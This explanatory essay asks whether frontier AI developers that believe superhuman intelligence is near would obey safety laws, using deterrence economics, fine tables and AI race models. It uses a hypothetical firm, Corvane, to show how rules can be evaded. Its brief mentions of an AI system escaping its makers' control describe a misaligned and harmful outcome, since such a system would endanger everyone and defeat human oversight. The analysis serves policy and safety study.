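# Will an AI developer that believes it is close to superhuman intelligence obey safety rules?

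## What the question is and which rules are at stake

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders have long forecast superhuman intelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task, and some of them now write as if it may be only a few years away. They also warn that people could lose control of such a system or use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies and governments have therefore drawn up safety rules on what a developer must test, what it must publish and when it must hold a model back.

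The question is whether the safety rules that apply to a frontier developer still change what it does when the people who run it believe it is close to building superhuman intelligence. Such a developer may expect to gain more from superhuman intelligence than it would lose to any fine, and it may fear that a rival will build it first.

The question is about what developers believe, because leaders act on what they expect. A company that thinks it is six months from superhuman AI has the same reasons to cut a safety test short whether or not it is right. A company that is six months away without knowing it will treat the test as routine. A reader who thinks superhuman AI is decades away can therefore still take the question seriously, as long as the developers believe it is close.

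Outsiders can't directly observe whether a company believes it is close to superhuman intelligence, and the company may have other motives for saying so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that the company's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit the firms it covers. A company's sacrifices for a belief are better evidence than its statements. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, contains some evidence of both kinds. Pachocki expects that the present speed of progress could carry on into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but doesn't prioritize this, because it feels more urgency about self-improvement and about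 automating safety research.

"Close" is also imprecise. Pachocki points out that an AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by exceeding people at enough things, even if not at everything. A developer could therefore have to decide whether to obey safety rules well before anyone agreed that its model was superhuman.

### What the belief changes

A developer that believes it is close to superhuman intelligence may expect to gain more from building it, and may expect courts and rivals to matter less afterwards. Both are reasons to press on. The belief may also make the danger seem greater, which is a reason for restraint.

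The main drawback of safety rules for a developer is delay. An ordinary software firm that waits three months for a test loses roughly three months of sales from the new product. A developer that expects the first superhuman system to transform medicine, industry and the balance of power between states may think that the same three months decide who gets the whole prize. Developers' leads are short enough to make this plausible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

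Nor does the prize have to be money. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and counts leaving the technology to authoritarian powers among the costs of not building it. Pachocki explains OpenAI's early pursuit of computing power as the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what advanced AI does to the world. Someone with motives like these could break a rule with a clear conscience, and it is hard to see how a fine would deter a person who thinks the alternative is millions of avoidable deaths. (How far penalties can match even the commercial prize is a separate calculation.)

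The danger works differently, because a system that escaped its makers' control would harm them along with everyone else. This is a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that one developer creates and that would fall on all of them. It gives a developer a selfish reason for caution, even where no law applies. Pachocki calls for "extreme caution" and writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to. He thinks racing ahead regardless of the consequences looks absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks,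 mainly to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as its makers intend).

However, danger gives a developer a reason for restraint only to the extent that the developer thinks its own model is the source. The strongest argument Pachocki sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might reach superhuman AI first. A developer can treat danger as a reason to hurry if it thinks that somebody will build superhuman AI anyway and that it is more careful than other developers.

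Fines, lawsuits, lost customers and retaliation by rivals come after a developer breaks a rule, often years after. They deter a developer only if it expects to still be answerable to courts and exposed to competition by then. A company that expected its system to give it a lead nobody could close, or resources no agency could match, would give these penalties little weight, or in the extreme case none.

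This is the most speculative of the three effects. Neither Pachocki nor Amodei claims that his company will become too powerful for the law to control, and both ask governments for more laws. Pachocki does worry about extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do the work of thousands of experts. A developer in that position might stop caring about courts, but it is an inference that this prospect affects how developers behave now. Believing that it is close to superhuman intelligence could also give a developer more reason to follow the rules, if it expects governments to stay in charge and to examine its past conduct closely.

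A developer's belief that it is close to superhuman intelligence does not by itself determine whether it will obey safety rules. Anyone who is sure that it would cheat, or sure that it would obey, must also have judged whether the prize and the reduced weight it gives to what happens afterward outweigh its fear.

### The kinds of rule

Rules differ in who writes them and in what happens to a developer that ignores them. The weakest is a company's own safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise to a government, such as the White House accord of 2026, is made to a more powerful party, but courts usually can't enforce it. Frameworks and promises to governments are both voluntary commitments, meaning public safety promises that no law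 requires and no court enforces as such. A disclosure law is a binding rule, meaning a legal duty backed by a sanction, but it only requires the developer to publish things such as test results or incidents, after which the developer may go ahead. An approval law forbids the developer to train or release a model until some authority agrees, so it is the only one of these rules that could stop a developer when it most wanted to proceed.

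The same limit can take more than one of these forms. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on improving the next ones. Lotz describes this as a voluntary experiment. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation, according to Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, which cites Reuters. The voluntary wait may be shorter simply because it is a trial. The difference is also what one would expect from a company that will accept a longer delay when its rivals have to accept it too.

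A common rule is attractive because it binds every competing developer at once, so nobody loses the lead if everyone waits. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one developer alone would merely change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pachocki wants frameworks like his own company's to become "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Lotz notes that US states have led the country's AI regulation so far.

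The point at which a rule applies also matters a good deal, because developers use their models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased system, which it called Model 2, "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks the model carries out on its own). It had no plans to release the system, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A law that required approval only before release would not cover such a model, however capable, so a developer could obey the law while using its strongest system to help build the next one.

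### Four ways of not being constrained

A rule can fail to restrain a developer even if no one breaks it. In a hypothetical case, a law forbids a company called Corvane to use more than a certain amount of computing power to train any model until an agency has approved its safety tests. Corvane has also promised, in a published framework, to stop training if a model proves able to break into power grids on its own.

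The most straightforward option is open breach, in which Corvane trains a model above the limit without applying for approval. It expects that by the time any fine arrives, revenue from the model will have covered it. The breach is "open" because it clearly violates the wording of the law, even if Corvane keeps it secret.

Corvane could instead choose formal compliance, which means meeting a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. It could train two models, each slightly under the limit, and join them into one system as capable as the model the agency would have examined.

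If Corvane's own framework is the obstacle, the company can rewrite the rule. A few weeks before the power-grid test, it publishes a new version under which it will stop training only if no rival has a comparable model. The model then fails the test, but a rival has a comparable one, so Corvane continues training, as the new policy allows.

Lastly, it can get the law changed. Corvane's lobbyists persuade the legislature to raise the computing limit tenfold before the next training run begins. Corvane can then lawfully train the model it always meant to train, and it does.

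Only the open breach is non-compliance in law, because non-compliance means violating a legal duty that is in force at the time. The prohibition's wording does not cover the two smaller models. The framework was Corvane's own policy, which it was free to amend, and the old computing limit no longer existed when the big training run started. But a court may interpret a statute according to its purpose and decide that the two joined models were one model all along. A legislature may also require developers to follow their published frameworks, in which case departing from a framework would be a breach, though amending it first might not be.

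A company that obeys a safety law may also still be liable if something goes wrong. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei argues that, under future law, complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care.

A developer can thus defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking the law. Three of Corvane's four manoeuvres would lead to no convictions, although in each it did what the rule was meant to prevent. The question of whether a developer will obey must therefore cover both whether it breaks the law and whether the rules constrain it at all.

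Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities under the company's framework. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. That rise made up about 85 percent of the drop, so the total hardly changed. The restriction met its purpose if that was to keep a dangerous model in a safe place, but it achieved very little if the purpose was to slow AI development down. OpenAI drew much the same lesson, that researchers will find other uses for computing power freed by a new control.

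### Why the question is practical now

Until recently this question was mostly hypothetical. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster "since roughly this summer", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour days of work by AI agents) for every human workday. Anthropic said that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research and development, under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Sources told Mills, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), that both companies also hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

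None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement. "We are not there yet," Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published in June. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and it reports that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These limits bear on whether a developer is right to believe it is close to superhuman intelligence, but they do little to show that the belief is absent. A company with a date in its plans is already making choices with that belief in mind.

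Several kinds of evidence bear on what such a company would do. Economists' models of fines and races show what follows from assumed losses and rewards. Experimenters have given people and language models small versions of the choice, with real but low stakes. The AI companies have a record of promises and a short history under binding law, and their leaders and staff have described what they intend to do. In other industries, firms have stood to gain a great deal by breaking a rule, though their leaders never thought the gain would change the course of history.

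No one has yet observed the case that would settle this question, in which a developer is convinced that superhuman intelligence is within its reach, a binding rule would require it to give that up, and outsiders can see what it chooses. Mills reports that even the companies' internal models have yet to surpass people in virtually every field. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies set the terms themselves.

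The need for a choice that outsiders can see may be the hardest to meet, because the critical decisions would concern models that only the developer's staff can examine. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's and check whether it keeps its commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If a developer has none, the lack of any known breach is weak evidence that it has kept the rules.

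## Whether penalties can outweigh the prize

In the standard economic account, whether people obey the law depends on how likely outsiders are to detect a breach and how large the punishment is. In *Crime and Punishment*, the founding essay of the economics of crime, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, people can become offenders because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, without having unusual motives. The same reasoning applies to companies and gives a rough test of whether a fine could deter a frontier developer.

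### When breaking a rule pays

Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the offender's gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. The offender keeps the gain minus the punishment with probability p, and the whole gain otherwise. If a company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, the expression simplifies to Y − p × f.

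The company then compares this with what it would earn by keeping the law. Call the extra gain from the breach G and the fine F. The company obeys if

G < p × F

The expected penalty is the sanction multiplied by the probability that a court or regulator imposes it. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100. A risk-neutral person who stood to gain $150 from the offense would commit it.

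All this takes for granted that a convicted offender pays. A developer that expects to build superhuman intelligence may doubt that, so the inequality needs another factor. Let e be the probability, in the developer's own estimate, that courts will still be able to collect from it when the penalty falls due:

G < p × e × F

For an ordinary firm, e is close to 1 and can be left out, and neither Becker nor Stigler includes it. It matters here because the fine has to exceed G ÷ (p × e), so each halving of e doubles the fine a government would need.

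### The fines on the books

A company's valuation is roughly what investors think all its future profits are worth today, not cash it holds, so it already includes some of the prize. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share offering laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. In the end OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was nearing $70 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*.

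The maximum penalties below come from the text of California's SB 53 in the AI-law database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025), the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, and the European Commission's *Article 101*, which covers fines under the EU AI Act for makers of general-purpose models. The second-to-last column compares each penalty with the value of a $1.25 trillion company. For the EU penalty, it assumes the company has a yearly turnover of $70 billion.

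| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $1.25 trillion | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | 1 part in 1,250,000 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 part in 417,000 for a later violation | New York State Senate |
| New York RAISE Act, operating without a filed disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | 1 part in 3.4 million for a full year | New York State Senate |
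| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1 part in 595 ($2.1 billion) | European Commission |

The American fines are financially negligible for a company of this size. The EU fine is not, but its maximum, 3 percent of annual turnover, is only eleven days' revenue. Suppose a rule made a developer hold back a product for three months. If the product would have brought in more than 12 percent of the company's revenue over that period, the lost sales would exceed the maximum EU fine, even if the developer were certain to be fined. So even a developer that gave no thought to superhuman intelligence could find it cheaper to break the rule and pay the fine.

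The gain from breaking a rule depends on what the rule demands, so not every fine should be measured against the value of a frontier model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. A company that fails to publish a report on time avoids some work and perhaps some embarrassment, and a fine of a million dollars might be about right for that. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, which is a different aim from making penalties outweigh the prize. But both laws also penalise a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, and here the fine can be far smaller than the gain. If the framework requires the company to stop training, ignoring it could be worth billions, yet the maximum fine is the same as for failing to publish a document.

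Legislators considered larger penalties than those now in law. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's 2026 amendment cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. An earlier California bill would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a hypothetical training run that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

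### What fine would be needed

Take Corvane again, the invented company that the law forbids to train a model above a certain size without approval. It is considering an open breach, and the calculation needs four assumptions:

- Corvane is worth $1.25 trillion, like OpenAI in November 2026.
- The breach would put it three months further ahead, and it values that lead at $50 billion, or 4 percent of what it is worth.
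- There is one chance in four that the regulator detects the breach, proves it and imposes the fine.
- Corvane is risk-neutral and counts only money.

Only the valuation has a source; the other three figures are guesses, chosen to be easy to follow and change. If the chance of punishment is one in four and Corvane is sure that courts will still be able to collect, the fine has to exceed $200 billion to outweigh a gain of $50 billion. The table shows what happens as that confidence falls.

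| Corvane's belief that the fine will be enforceable (e) | Fine needed | Share of Corvane's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 billion | 16 percent |
| 0.5 | $400 billion | 32 percent |
| 0.25 | $800 billion | 64 percent |
| 0.16 | $1.25 trillion | 100 percent |
| 0.1 | $2 trillion | 160 percent |
| 0 | No fine is large enough | – |

Even the penalty in the top row is about 95 times the EU maximum, and California would have to fine 200,000 separate violations at a million dollars each to reach it. The existing fines could still be too small even if the $50 billion figure were far too high. At a one-in-four chance of punishment, the EU maximum deters only breaches worth less than $525 million to Corvane, which is 0.04 percent of the company's value. If punishment were certain, the same fine would deter breaches worth up to $2.1 billion.

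The lower rows are less plausible. Corvane can't be sure that its breach will make it untouchable, and if the gamble fails, courts will still be able to fine it. If it sees a 20 percent chance of escaping the reach of any court, e is 0.8 and the fine needed rises only from $200 billion to $250 billion. For e to fall to 0.1, Corvane would have to be 90 percent sure of escaping. A developer could be that confident, but this is a far stronger belief than thinking that superhuman intelligence is close. At lower levels of confidence, the main problems with fines are that they are small compared with the gain and that regulators may not catch the offender.

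In Becker's analysis, doubling the probability of punishment deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the punishment does, but an offender who likes risk responds more to the probability. Nobody has measured the attitude to risk of the people who run frontier developers. If they like risk, better inspection would deter them more than a proportionate increase in the fine, by making punishment more likely.

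### Why governments can't just raise the fine

A government can set a fine of any size, but it can't collect more than the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

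In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, and spending more makes an accident less likely. The best amount for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral firm that is liable for any harm it causes can lose no more than its assets. If the harm would exceed those assets, the firm minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times its assets. It therefore spends too little on care, and if its assets are small enough, it spends nothing.

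Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $2 billion safety measure would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1.25 billion to a company that can lose at most $1.25 trillion, so on financial grounds alone the company would skip it. A smaller developer with a similarly dangerous model would have even less reason to pay for it.

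The same ceiling applies to Corvane's fine. If Corvane has a one-in-four chance of being punished and can lose at most $1.25 trillion, no fine can deter a breach it values at more than about $312 billion, even if it fully expects courts to keep working. The ceiling is somewhat higher if a court can also seize what the breach has earned. A company that thinks a few months' lead decides who gets superhuman intelligence could easily value a breach above the ceiling, and a company whose motive isn't money may not put a dollar value on it at all.

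Shavell identifies ways to soften the problem. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so it has a stronger reason to take care than under a rule that makes it pay regardless. Insurance could also provide more money to pay for the harm a firm causes, but firms have little reason to buy it voluntarily. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that they would never have had to bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers requiring insurance for anyone who takes part in a dangerous activity. The requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't, so an insurer of a frontier developer would need to see how the company tests models that only its staff can use. Even then, no insurer could cover the worst outcomes. Basu reports that Anthropic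 warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Very large fines can also remove the incentive to avoid worse violations, a problem Stigler discusses under the name of marginal deterrence. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Likewise, if any violation could bankrupt Corvane, once it has trained one unapproved model it has nothing more to lose by hiding the model or training a bigger one. Stigler concludes that the expected penalty should rise with the expected gain, so that a larger offence is never more profitable than a smaller one. A flat cap stops the penalty from rising with the gain. SB 53 scales its fine by severity, but only up to a million dollars, so the maximum fine is the same for a breach worth $50 million and one worth $50 billion. The EU cap grows with the company's turnover, which may have little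 to do with what a particular breach was worth.

Stigler also points out that repeat offenders are easier to catch. If the chance of detection is one in four each time, somebody who offends four times has a 68 percent chance of at least one conviction. This favours rare offences with very large gains, such as a developer breaking a rule only once, when it thinks the prize is within reach. However, Stigler expects the state to pursue large offences more tenaciously, and a trillion-dollar company with huge data centres is a conspicuous suspect.

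### Sanctions that act before success

The penalties discussed so far would come after a violation. A regulator might instead stop the project while it is under way, through a court injunction, a refused approval or an order cutting off chips or cloud computing. Corvane's view of future courts wouldn't matter then, because today's courts and suppliers would be enough to stop the project.

The harm from such a sanction also grows with the value of the prize. Suppose that the regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching Corvane in time, and that if caught, Corvane gains no lead and must stop work while its rivals continue. If every month of lead is worth the same, Corvane has a three-in-four chance of gaining three months and a one-in-four chance of losing as many months as the stop lasts. The two balance at nine months, so a longer stop would deter it without any fine. If Corvane decided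 that its three-month lead was worth $5 trillion rather than $50 billion, the fine needed would rise a hundredfold, to $20 trillion, but the stop needed would still be nine months, because each month lost would also be worth a hundred times more.

This calculation depends on the chance of catching a breach in time, which is harder than catching it eventually. If that chance were one in ten, the stop would have to last more than 27 months to deter a breach. The calculation also assumes that the developer has a position to lose. If Corvane believed that obeying the rule meant certain defeat by a rival, a forced stop would leave it no worse off than obedience, so it would risk breaking the rule. The deterrent is therefore weakest for a company that thinks it is behind in a race that only one company can win.

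Existing law contains little of this kind. SB 53 itself provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases, and otherwise leaves the state's Attorney General to sue for the civil penalty. New York's law forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day. The EU goes furthest. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. The penalty for refusing is again a fine, set out in Article 101. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling also concern a model's availability on the market, so these powers might not cover an internal system like Anthropic's Model 2.

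Computing power may be the most practical point of control, since a developer can't train a frontier model without running a great many chips for weeks or months. A cloud company or chip maker that was legally ordered to stop serving Corvane would have a smaller share of the prize to gain by refusing, and a whole business to protect. Some suppliers stand to gain more, however, because they own part of the developer they supply. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of the company.

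Criminal liability for executives makes individuals weigh their own risks as well as the company's. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it can't serve a prison sentence for anyone, and Becker notes that prison generally costs people more if they could earn more outside. A chief executive who expected to change history might accept the risk, but the engineers and managers needed for the breach would each risk prison for a tiny fraction of the $50 billion. The threat still depends partly on their expecting future courts to enforce the law, because a trial would come after the breach, although an arrest can come early. None of the penalties in the table includes prison.

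### Reasons to obey besides punishment

The inequality predicts that a company will break any rule whose expected penalty is too small. Becker's own theory also includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and it counts psychic income as well as money, so a dislike of breaking the law can deter someone even when the penalty is too small. Some behaviour of frontier developers is hard to explain by fines alone. When a watchdog group alleged at least three breaches of SB 53, OpenAI faced at most a few million dollars in penalties, but it said it was "confident" in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A denial takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that the company would have given up anything valuable to comply. It does suggest that being seen as a lawbreaker can harm a company beyond the statutory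 penalty.

Investors could impose a much larger penalty than regulators. A 1 percent fall in a valuation of $1.25 trillion is $12.5 billion, about six times the EU maximum. OpenAI's valuation in November was $150 billion below the one it had sought in September. The gap may have had nothing to do with safety, but it shows how much more investors can take away than regulators can. But investors would also share in the prize, so they might punish a breach that brought lawsuits but forgive one that brought a decisive lead. OpenAI's reasons for postponing its share offering are also unclear. Basu reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", while Dina quotes him as wanting to "get our feet under us". The company was seeking private money at the same time.

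Researchers who would resign over a breach reduce what the developer gains from it, and researchers who would report it raise the chance of punishment. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report violations to the authorities, and this protection may deter developers more than the law's fines do. If whistleblowers raised the share of breaches that are detected from a quarter to a half, the fine needed to deter Corvane would fall from $200 billion to $100 billion. Staff can only act on breaches they know about, however, and fewer may know what their company is doing as AI agents take over more of the research.

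## Mathematical models of developers racing each other

The $50 billion that Corvane hoped to gain from a three-month lead was a guess, and the actual value depended partly on its rivals. A lead is worth less if rivals speed up in response, and worth nothing if one of them causes a catastrophe that ruins the whole industry. Economists and philosophers have built models in which several developers choose how fast to go while taking each other's choices into account. Most of these models leave out regulators and fines, so they show how far competition and fear of disaster would restrain developers without rules, and how much restraint rules would have to add.

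### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

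A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when the maximum capability, μ, is large, because teams then usually differ a lot in skill and cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster with n teams is

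1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The danger grows with the number of teams because a team's lack of precautions hurts it only if it wins. With more teams it wins less often, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, while a small cut improves its chances as much as before.

The formulas change if the teams know their own capability, or everyone's. For fully hostile teams (e = 1) and μ = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

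| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

The two-team race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will gamble on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. If everyone's capability is public and the leader is half a unit ahead of a fully hostile rival, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

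*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft of a paper that appeared in 2024, points out that two of the assumptions are extreme: that even the tiniest lead guarantees a win, and that only the winner's AI can do any harm. In the draft's own model, a small lead only improves a team's odds. Public information can still reveal that two teams are close and set off a dangerous sprint, but it can also reveal that they are far apart, and then both relax. The researchers found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. They also found that the race becomes riskier if the losers' systems can cause disasters too, partly because each team then relies on the others to be careful.

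### When pacing can last

The teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level only once, whereas real developers watch each other for years and can change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing, or developing at full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing means slowing down so that safety work keeps up.

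Nothing bad can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a shared hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. Until then, a firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

with α larger than β. A firm's profit therefore rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but it still grows if both advance equally. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

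Suppose that α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, that the hazard h is the same everywhere above the threshold, and that two equal firms start exactly on it. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, so for each unit of present profit their future is worth

1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

If both race, profits grow at 0.2, but a disaster could end them at any time. This risk works like extra discounting, and the future is worth

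1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2 + h) = 1 ÷ (0.1 + h)

Without any hazard, racing would be worth 10. Racing together and pacing together are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1, and above that both firms would rather pace together. But neither firm can choose for both, so what each will do also depends on how it expects the other to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for strategies that neither firm would want to abandon, whatever the two capabilities happen to be. They find two cutoffs for the hazard:

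(1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.10

(1 − g) × α = 0.25

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one unit of time above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 percent | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 10 percent | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.15 | 14 percent | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 18 percent | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 26 percent | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

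The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows to the speed of the threshold gives up profit growth at a rate of (1 − g) × α. If its rival also slows, the firm recovers some of this loss because the rival takes less business from it. If the rival keeps racing, a leader recovers nothing, so it will slow down only if avoiding the danger is worth the whole loss.

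At a hazard of 0.20, two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, although both would be better off if both paced. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a firm with a small lead would end up with about 1.5 percent less if it paced until its rival caught up than if it raced throughout. That loss is small, but the firm still races because pacing would add only a short period of safety.

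If the hazard is between the cutoffs, a law may only need to give each developer confidence that the other will slow down, because slowing down is then in both their interests. Below the lower cutoff, a developer would gain by racing even if its rival slowed down, so the law would need a penalty large enough to remove that gain.

A model that is already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so the length of the pause matters. At a hazard of 0.20, two equal firms would wait for safety to catch up only if this took less than about 1.6 units of time; otherwise they would keep racing. Developers whose models are far ahead of safety research may therefore have less reason to stop than developers that have only just passed the threshold. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and pacing would be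 the only outcome left at a hazard of 0.20.

A developer that thinks superhuman intelligence is close may expect greater rewards from capability, which raises α and both cutoffs and so favours racing. It may also expect more danger, which raises h and favours pacing. In the model, both firms agree on these numbers. In reality, one developer may think the hazard is 0.20 while its rival thinks it is 0.05, and the rival would then race whatever the first developer did.

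### Hidden progress and transparency

Firms in the basic model see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a deployment lag, the time between a company building an AI model and releasing it publicly. Each firm keeps to a slower pace until it sees that its rival has sped up, and then races forever. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the length of the lag, and it keeps its lead when its rival responds.

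With the same invented numbers, pacing can last at a hazard of 0.12 only if the lag is shorter than about 0.7 units of time, or eight months if one unit is a year. At 0.20, the lag can be up to 4.6 units. Above 0.25, pacing can last however long the lag is, and below 0.10 it can't last at all. But if there is a lag, a race between equal firms is also possible at any hazard, because a firm that slowed down alone wouldn't reduce the danger while its rival kept pushing the frontier forward.

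Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators. Their model may understate the problem because it assumes that a hidden system produces neither profit nor harm until it is released. A company can profit from using an unreleased system internally, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and a dangerous system could escape before release.

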